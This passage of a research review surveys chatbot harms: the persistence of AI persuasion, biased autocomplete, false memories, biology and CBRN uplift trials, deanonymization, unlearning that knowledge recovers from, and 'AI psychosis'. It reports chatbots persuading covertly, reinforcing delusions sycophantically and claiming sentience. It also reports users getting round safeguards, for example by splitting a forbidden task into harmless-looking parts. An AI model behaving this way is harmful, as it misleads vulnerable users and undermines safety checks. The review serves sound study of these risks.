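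Some effects do not fade on this timescale. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment on intellectual humility, roughly the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. The gain in humility was the same after 14 days as at first.

| Experiment | What changed | Follow-up | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 14 days | About 100% |
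| Velez and colleagues | Views of social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | Policy opinions | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, humans | Policy opinions | 5–10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The experiments differ in topic, model and participants, so the figures in the persistence column do not form a single curve. The experiments do suggest that most of the effect of one political conversation disappears within a year, without anyone correcting it.

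### A fading belief and a finished act

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran an experiment on behaviour. After a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. By then neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

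Save the Children kept the first donation after the persuasion had worn off. The gift was hardly a harm, and nothing suggests that the donors regretted it. But the same sequence would apply to money sent to a fraudster or a vote cast for a candidate because of a false story.

Researchers also cannot infer what people will do from how far their opinions move. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which the effects of different models and strategies on attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour. A chatbot that barely changes someone's opinion may therefore still get them to sign something. Prompting a chatbot to give information about the issue increased its effect on attitudes but not on behaviour.

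The date of a decision therefore matters more than what the person eventually believes. If two groups of voters had the same misleading conversation about a referendum, one the evening before the vote and the other ten months earlier, the follow-up figures suggest that the first group's opinions would be shifted by about 12.9 points on average when they voted, and the second group's by about 1.9. A survey a year after the vote might find almost no trace of the conversation in either group. T, the time before the effect becomes permanent, ends for a vote when the voter hands in her ballot. For a purchase, it may end when the shop stops accepting returns. Fading can correct a belief without anyone noticing the error, but it helps only people who have not yet acted.

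Two measurements are not enough to determine how much of the effect would remain on a particular date between them. If the effect lost the same fraction every month for ten months, it would shrink by about 17% a month, and 10.7 of the original 12.9 points would remain after the first. If it instead fell as quickly as in the 2025 study, only about 5 points would remain after a month, and these would fade slowly. Both paths can end at 1.9 points, but for a vote held a month after the conversation, the first implies about twice the effect of the second.

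Velez and colleagues found tentative evidence that the early drop is steep. In their main experiment, a chatbot slipped arguments about a policy into ordinary conversations over eight weeks. The effect was 0.034 standard deviations overall, 0.059 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the week before the final survey, and 0.099 among those with an opening within a day of it. People chose what to discuss and when, so these groups may differ in other ways.

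An average also doesn't show how much the fading varies between people. A remaining shift of 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept a little of the effect, or that about one person in seven kept all of it and the others lost it. The second case is more worrying for irreversible harm, because those few people still hold the belief when they get a chance to act on it.

### Biased suggestions and the limits of warnings

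A writing assistant that suggests the next few words can influence people less openly than a chatbot that argues for a view. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes the shift as "likely transient", but this seems to have been a judgement rather than a measurement.

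*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments with 2,582 people that tested whether warnings reduce the influence of a biased AI writing assistant. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not realise that it was biased or had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. The message afterwards is closer to a correction, and people's attitudes stayed shifted after they received it.

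Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that a chatbot can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their political attitudes by about 48%. Telling them which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference. Participants answered straight after the conversation, so how long the protection lasts is unknown. The researchers also caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, such as belief in a conspiracy theory.

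Labelling a text as AI-generated does little to reduce its persuasiveness. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, nearly everyone who saw such a label believed it, but the messages were about as persuasive as when the label named a human author. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. People seem to resist a message more when they have reason to think its source is biased than when they only know that the source is a machine.

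That does not explain why the warnings failed with autocomplete, since those participants also learned about the bias. Perhaps a person in a conversation can look at an argument and reject it, whereas someone who accepts a suggested phrase has, in a sense, made the argument herself. The experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on classification tasks. In the last, a general warning did not stop people from following an AI's wrong suggestions while they were using it, but it did make them less likely to repeat its errors later on their own.

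### False memories after a chatbot interview

Text can also change what people remember having seen. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleague Palmer showed that people who watched a film of a car accident gave different speed estimates depending on whether the question said the cars had "hit" or "collided". Loftus later worked with Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues on a version of this research with chatbots, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024).

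Researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some participants then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. These participants answered in a survey, with a chatbot that only read out the questions, or with a chatbot built on a language model. The researchers had told the language-model chatbot to agree with people's answers, so when a participant accepted the false detail, the chatbot praised them and elaborated on the detail. A control group answered no misleading questions.

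In the test that followed, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot gave false answers to 36.4% of the five critical items, compared with 21.6% after the survey and 10.8% in the control group. A week later the chatbot group's figure was 36.8%, so the false memories had not faded.

Persistence in the sense used here was lower, however, because the control group's errors rose to 20.4% over the same week as their memories deteriorated. The gap between the groups narrowed from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, about 64% of the original effect. The chatbot group remained more confident in its false memories than the control group was.

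Chan and colleagues did not test whether a correction would remove the false memories. Correction is particularly difficult here because a witness's memory may be the only record of what happened, whereas the conspiracy theories in the other experiments concerned public matters that a second chatbot could look into. In the experiment, anyone could replay the video and see that there was no car. Without a video, a police officer who learned that the interview had been misleading could tell the witness, but neither of them could reliably separate what she saw from what the chatbot suggested, so her original memory would be lost as evidence. The sample was small and the chatbot's instructions were unusually bad, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

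### What paid participants cannot show

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to have a conversation on a topic the researchers chose, so they measure the effect of a persuasive conversation but not how often people have one. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service to find out. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for another eight weeks. One version looked for natural openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Other participants used a normal chatbot throughout, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, as in a typical survey experiment.

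Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, these effects correspond to differences of 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden version had few opportunities to persuade, because it raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations and four in ten users never encountered it. This was despite features the researchers had added to steer people towards economic topics. When it did raise the subject, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also found this version slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

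Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, and their results give some support to OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its list of tracked risks. They also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. Their participants were still paid, agreed to have at least ten conversations a week, and knew they were in a study.

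For other kinds of harm, paid samples may understate the danger. A session of ten or fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor model of confiding in the same one every night for months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people who would never volunteer for such conversations may respond differently, and that a £1 donation is a low-stakes decision. Average effects also don't show how strongly the most affected people react. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, 7% of those who heard the case for a conspiracy moved at least 40 points towards it. A sample of a thousand can measure a group of that size, but it will probably miss a reaction that occurs in one in a hundred thousand readers, and a widely used chatbot has many readers who would react that way.

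Experiments also make corrections look easier to deliver than they are. After Jakesch's study of writing assistants, the researchers privately messaged participants, inviting them to read an explanation of the experiment and a balanced account of the arguments about social media. They paid 50 cents for reading this material, and 1,469 people finished it, in a median time of 109 seconds. A company that discovers an error in last month's answers may not know which readers believed it, and those readers have no particular reason to open a correction.

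## Trials and technical tests on disclosed information

Corrections cannot help when the harmful text is true, a risk Bostrom calls an information hazard. If a chatbot explains how to make something dangerous, or reveals the owner of an anonymous account to a stalker, the harm it does depends on what the reader could have found out without it.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers measure the difference with an uplift trial. They recruit novices, people with little training in the subject, and randomly assign them to two groups with the same task and amount of time. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the other can use only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. Experts or instruments score the work, ideally without anyone knowing which group it came from. The uplift is the gap between the groups' scores.

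Without a comparison group that uses the internet but not the model, researchers would attribute everything the model's users achieved to the model, including whatever they would have learned from a textbook or a video. Even with such a group, results from different trials can be hard to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word does not specify the study design or exactly what the researchers estimated.

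Most of the published trials concern biology, where the fear is that a novice could learn to produce a dangerous virus.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory, working alone on tasks that model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

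That interval is wide enough to be compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Forecasters also overestimated the success rates. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts averaged 12% without AI and 27% with it.

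The AI group did better on most of the less demanding measures. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial therefore makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

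### Answers and plans on paper

Trials that test only written work have tended to find that AI helps more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. Only 47 participants were in the randomized part of the study. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

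The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a similar result for writing laboratory protocols. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for people using the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also says that in its internal studies novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more did better. It published no figures for those studies, and Hong and colleagues did not find that people who used AI more were more successful.

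The largest trial using written plans found much less uplift in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a model before its release. They had 527 non-experts write plans for assigned attack scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used the model from the start, another never had it, and a third wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. Only the radiological plans showed what the researchers counted as material uplift.

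The study used a strict standard, under which an improvement had to be statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. A model that only helped people revise plans would not meet this standard, even if the help was real. Most of the researchers worked for Amazon, which was testing the model to decide whether to release it.

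### Why the two kinds of trial disagree

On a written test, a novice can sometimes score well by copying a language model's answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to use the answer to produce a result, and a failure at any step can undo all the earlier work.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of having a sound plan from 20% to 60%, while her chance of carrying out a sound plan stays at 10%. A trial that scored only written plans would find a large effect. In a laboratory trial, the success rate would also triple, from 2% to 6%. But with 75 people in each group, the researchers could expect only one or two successes without AI and four or five with it. They would probably report no significant difference, even though AI had helped as much as in the written trial.

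Researchers disagree about how much of the real gap comes from missing hand skills. Rodriguez and others at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, worked with the research institute RAND to review the participants' conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial. In one task, people had to choose the right materials at a computer before doing anything by hand. The original count was that 56 people in the AI group chose correctly and only 12 of them finished, which suggests that poor handwork stopped the rest. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. The 12 who finished are 41% of those 29, so much of the failure came before the handwork, and the models' advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

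In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even unsupervised, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports their estimate, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks. It also partly supports the view that tacit knowledge is a barrier, because both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, apparently because some things are easier to learn by watching.

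Trials may also understate what a determined person could do. One of the trial's researchers, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), pointed out that participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. However, the trial excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could stop a real novice before they reached the steps it tested.

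### Personal data from training text

Dangerous knowledge harms people whom the reader may never have heard of. With private information, the victim is usually the person described.

Developers train language models on text that includes email addresses and phone numbers, and a model can reproduce some of that text exactly. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a test on GPT-J-6B, an older model that anyone can download. Its training data included the Enron emails, the published correspondence of a bankrupt energy company. The researchers prompted the model 5,000 times with only an empty email header. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails.

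If a prompt ends with "please send an email to", a model will almost always continue with something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. To avoid counting invented addresses as leaks, the researchers counted only addresses they could find in the training data.

*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) describes two attacks that extract personal details from a model. One prompts the model with the words that came just before the detail in the training text, and the other starts from little more than the person's name. The first recovers more but is less worrying, since someone who has the surrounding text may well have the detail too. Neither test shows how often current chatbots reveal a stranger's details in response to ordinary questions.

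### Naming anonymous authors

People can lose their anonymity even if no model has memorised anything about them. Many write under a pseudonym and reveal a city, an employer or an unusual hobby over the years, trusting that nobody will bother to combine these details.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify people from what they post online. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A model summarised each person's posts, and an AI agent searched the web for someone who matched. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

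Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because people who link to a LinkedIn profile are not trying to stay anonymous. A more realistic test used interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent apparently identified nine correctly and probably misidentified two. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the true rate is uncertain.

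The agent searches the web, but the harm begins only when somebody reads the name. The team also built a version that compares two fixed collections of profiles without searching the web. With a threshold set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of an older technique. Closing an account after it has been linked would not help its owner much. Wrong matches cause a different harm, because they attribute a stranger's posts to someone who did not write them.

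### Private conversations in search results

In the best-documented leaks, chatbot users create a link to share a conversation, and search engines then list the page. These leaks do not involve memorised data or inference.

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn a feature that let search engines index shared ChatGPT conversations, after Fast Company found thousands of them on Google. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* puts the number at almost 4,500, some of them about mental health. Users had ticked a box to make the chats discoverable, but many seem to have misunderstood it or clicked it by accident. Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported that shared conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok had also turned up on Google, and that Grok's share function did not warn users that these could become public.

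In July 2026, conversations with Claude were exposed too. According to Fortune (2026), they reportedly included names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

How permanent such a leak is depends on what the text contains. The owner of a wallet can move the money to a new one if she acts before a thief does. Someone whose address has been disclosed can move house, but this is slow and expensive. If an employer or a relative has read about someone's depression, no later step restores that person's privacy.

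### Deletion requests and output filters

Early deletion can limit a leak. Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* reports that, after the ChatGPT exposure, OpenAI's head of information security said the company was working to have the conversations removed from search engines. Removal shortens the period in which new readers can find the pages, but other people, including the journalists who exposed the problem, had already read some of them.

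A request to delete training data is harder to carry out, because erasing a document from a company's collection does not change a model already trained on that document. The company would have to train a new model without the document or change what the existing one can produce.

Output filters are separate software that checks a model's answers and can block them before the user sees them, without altering the model. This is the right time to block information that can't be taken back, but filters can fail. For every system it has tested, the UK AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards that work across many kinds of harmful request. In some cases, these methods are becoming harder to find. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for biological requests in one system, but more than seven hours in another system released six months later.

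Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of novices with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, though some may have had difficulty without mentioning it. A person can also split a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. Lermen and colleagues describe an earlier researcher who got a model to identify some of the interviewed scientists this way.

### Unlearning, and whether the knowledge returns

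With unlearning, a developer tries to remove specific knowledge from a trained model without training it again from scratch. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in whatever direction lowers its error on a text. One common method simply reverses the direction for the text it is meant to lose. If w stands for the weights, L for the error on that text and η for the size of each step, ordinary training repeats

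w ← w − η∇L,

and unlearning replaces the minus with a plus. The model then becomes less likely to produce the text.

A model that stops giving an answer may still contain the knowledge behind it. To check, researchers train the model a little more on related material and test whether the answer comes back. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports such a test of unlearning methods. Most methods had reduced accuracy on the unwanted knowledge to below 0.4, where guessing would score 0.35. After one round of training on similar but different data, accuracy was above 0.45 for most of them, and after five rounds it was about 0.5. The new training data did not include the test questions, so the methods had very likely hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

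The extra training doesn't have to be hostile. *BLUR* (2025) cites work in which models that had unlearned biosecurity material regained some of it after training on harmless general text, which a customer might do for ordinary reasons. Sometimes the knowledge returns without any extra training. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) found that knowledge that seemed gone when they asked a single question often came back over a longer conversation. Stronger unlearning reduced this, but often by making the model's behaviour rigid rather than by removing the knowledge.

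Some unlearning methods have held up against retraining. The one proposed in the 2025 paper with the five rounds of retraining kept accuracy below 0.4 in every round. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports another that left only 3% of the unwanted answers recoverable after further training. In a harsher test, the researchers retrained the model on two of the five unlearned topics, and accuracy on the other three rose to 15% after 1,000 steps. The developers of both methods tested their own work, and an attacker may try something they did not think of. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that studies keep finding current techniques fragile. For now, unlearning is useful as an extra barrier, but it is not reliable enough to promise somebody that their data is gone.

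### Why nobody can recall published weights

All these remedies work only if a company still controls the model. It loses that control when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them and run the model on their own computers. The UK AI Security Institute explains that users can cheaply undo the training that makes such a model refuse requests, and can switch off its filters. If somebody discovers a weakness, the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. People will be able to extract the addresses in GPT-J-6B for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

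A company that keeps its weights private can respond to a bad result. Amazon retrained the model that had helped with radiological plans, updated its filters and tested it again before wider release. Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded their thresholds. The METR post defends running thorough trials only every six months or so by arguing that a company can tighten safeguards later if a trial turns out badly. It adds that this reasoning does not hold for releases that nobody can roll back.

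The laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. At the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best private ones. A model that anyone can download may therefore match the one under study before the results are out. Publishing the weights is the irreversible step, and it happens long before any particular user asks the model a question. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument for waiting applies directly to that step. Even a delay helps, because it gives people time to prepare defences against a capability before everybody has it.

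### The objection that it was already public

One objection is that a model discloses nothing if the information was already public. Most of the dangerous facts a chatbot could repeat are in libraries, and the clues that identify an anonymous author are in her own posts.

Even when a fact is public, a given person may not be able to find it, recognise it and use it in the time she has. A fair comparison therefore gives similar people the same task, hours and resources, but gives AI to only some of them, and measures what they achieve. For hands-on biology, the results support the objection that the information is already public fairly well. Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in finished work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, found limited evidence that general-purpose models had substantially increased threat-related capability beyond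 what internet access allowed. The objection is poorly supported for digital tasks, where AI produced large gains over internet access alone.

One long virology task was an exception in the study by Zhang and colleagues. People without AI scored 0.58 and people with it scored 0.53, a difference too small to be meaningful. For this task alone, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect that this removed most of the AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to search the literature. A missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task. If the researchers are right, the information was public, and the AI helped on other tasks partly by finding it.

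The choice of comparison can also hide uplift. In a trial with 20 participants, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet alone. People using Kimi K3 scored higher on average, 6.6 against 0.4, though the difference was not statistically significant. Comparing the two models is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam adds to the existing risk, but it cannot show how much either model helps beyond a search engine. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, and each of five successive models raises that figure by two percentage points. Every developer could truthfully report a negligible increase over the previous model, even though the share of novices who succeed had tripled to 15%.

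Lermen and colleagues largely accept that a skilled investigator would recognise the clues their system uses to identify anonymous authors, but the system makes the search cheaper. Their estimate that the same work could take a person hours is a judgement, because they did not test human investigators for comparison. Still, a search that costs a few dollars and needs no skill is available to a jealous former partner who would never have hired a detective. Calling the clues public leaves out the protection people had when finding them was expensive.

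The objection that the information was already available is weakest for the leaked conversations. Many users had shared a link with a friend or colleague without knowing that a search engine could list it. Before the links were listed, nobody else could have found the conversations.

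## Usage data and clinical studies on emotional harm

A chatbot can hurt someone without revealing a secret or making a factual error. Over weeks of conversation, a user may become lonelier, come to depend on the chatbot or grow more convinced of a delusion, and there may be no single sentence to retract. Researchers have studied this kind of harm by following users for a month, counting worrying messages, searching health records and reading the chat transcripts of people who became ill.

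### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

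On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to rule out the season or a holiday, either of which could have caused both changes.

The differences between the groups were small too. At equal daily use, people who typed were a little lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot than people who spoke, but no estimated difference exceeded 0.11 on scales that span three or four points. Even this comparison is hard to interpret because voice users chatted for longer. Six minutes a day was typical for them, but someone who typed for that long was unusually keen for the text group. Comparing people with equal use therefore brings back some of the differences that random assignment had removed.

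People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more by the end of the month. This was the clearest pattern, but participants chose how long to talk, so it is only a correlation. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The small changes suggest that a month of light use does most people little emotional harm, but this is uncertain because the study had no group that avoided chatbots. The study cannot show how talking to a chatbot for hours every night affects people.

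### A million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of users who write messages that suggest serious distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the estimates into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
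|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows cannot be added because the same person may appear in more than one. Multiplying the weekly figures by 52 would not give a yearly total, since many people probably appear week after week.

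These figures count what users wrote, not how often ChatGPT harmed them. A man who was planning suicide before he used ChatGPT, and who called a helpline because it suggested one, counts the same as a man whom it encouraged toward suicide. To estimate harm, OpenAI would need to know how often similar people reach the same state without using a chatbot.

Detection is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 80% of them flags 400 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds about 300. The company would then report about 0.07% of users, although three in seven of those flagged had no such signs and the detector had missed 100 people who did.

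Estimates of emotional use also depend on how it is measured. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 24% of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health, and an analysis by Anthropic that classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional. Both figures could be right, because someone who has used a chatbot for mental health may use it mostly for other things.

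### Delusions in health records

Newspapers have used the term "AI psychosis", which is not an established diagnosis, for cases in which people lose touch with reality during heavy chatbot use. Most reported cases involve delusions, which the American diagnostic manual quoted by Moore and colleagues defines as fixed beliefs "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". By this definition, even a prompt correction will not remove a false belief once it has become a delusion.

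Two groups have searched hospital records for such cases. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found 28 among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, or about one in 7,700. The researchers judged that the chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64% of these cases and was only the subject of the delusion in 21%. It rarely triggered new symptoms. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no evidence in their records that they had used it, so a delusion about a chatbot does not prove that a chatbot contributed.

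Of the 28 patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, 24 (86%) came to the doctors' attention after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The period after the release made up 57% of the study period. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had more reason to write about chatbot use, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was to blame.

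Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Aarhus University's *New research* quotes the project's leader, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who thinks this is "the tip of the iceberg" because the search could find only what clinicians had written down. He also says the study does not prove causation.

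In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, says he expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. His experience fits the Vanderbilt rate of one case in 7,700 patients, at which a clinic with 2,000 patients would probably see none in three years. Both record searches would miss people who never saw a psychiatrist or never mentioned the chatbot, so the true rate could be considerably higher and still be low.

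### How a conversation might feed a delusion

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a provisional mechanism in which a user's vulnerabilities combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. In the usual account, someone who is isolated or short of sleep brings an odd idea to the chatbot, which agrees and elaborates. The user replies with more confidence, and because the model bases its next answer partly on that reply, the answer is likely to go further in the same direction. As this continues, the user spends more time with the chatbot and less with people who might object.

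Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages exchanged between chatbots and 19 people who had reported psychological harm from them. The users or their families provided the messages. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or the conversation. A chatbot told one user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

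The people whose transcripts were studied had come forward because something had gone wrong, and the researchers had no comparable transcripts from users who stayed well. Sycophancy may be nearly as common in harmless conversations, such as those about holiday plans. A language model also did most of the labelling, and it agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample. The transcripts therefore show that the chatbots kept agreeing with people who were becoming deluded, but not that this agreement was unusual.

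*DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 affected users. The chatbots still behaved in ways associated with delusional spirals. No user read the new replies, so the test measures only the chatbots' behavior.

The evidence for escalation is more ambiguous. In the logs studied by Moore and colleagues, conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued for over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Such messages might increase users' involvement, but users who are already absorbed are also more likely to receive them and to keep talking.

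Nobody measured how firmly these users held their beliefs from one day to the next, so the claim that the chatbot's agreement strengthened their delusions is an inference. The false-memory study gives it some experimental support, because the agreeable interviewer made healthy witnesses more likely to accept false details. It is unknown whether people developing psychosis react in the same way or more strongly.

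Withdrawal from other people is the step in the mechanism with the weakest support. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot while his psychosis responded poorly to medication. But he was already withdrawn before his treatment began, and withdrawal is a common symptom of his illness. The chatbot may have replaced his friends, or he may have turned to it after he stopped seeing them.

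### Recovery, relapse and death

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports one of the better outcomes. A man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Within eight weeks he had severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. His symptoms gradually resolved after treatment in a psychiatric ward, and seven months after discharge he was well and working full-time.

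He recovered, though any embarrassment over the messages to politicians may last longer. Like the methotrexate patient who spent four days in hospital, he needed treatment, and by then a better answer from the chatbot would probably not have been enough.

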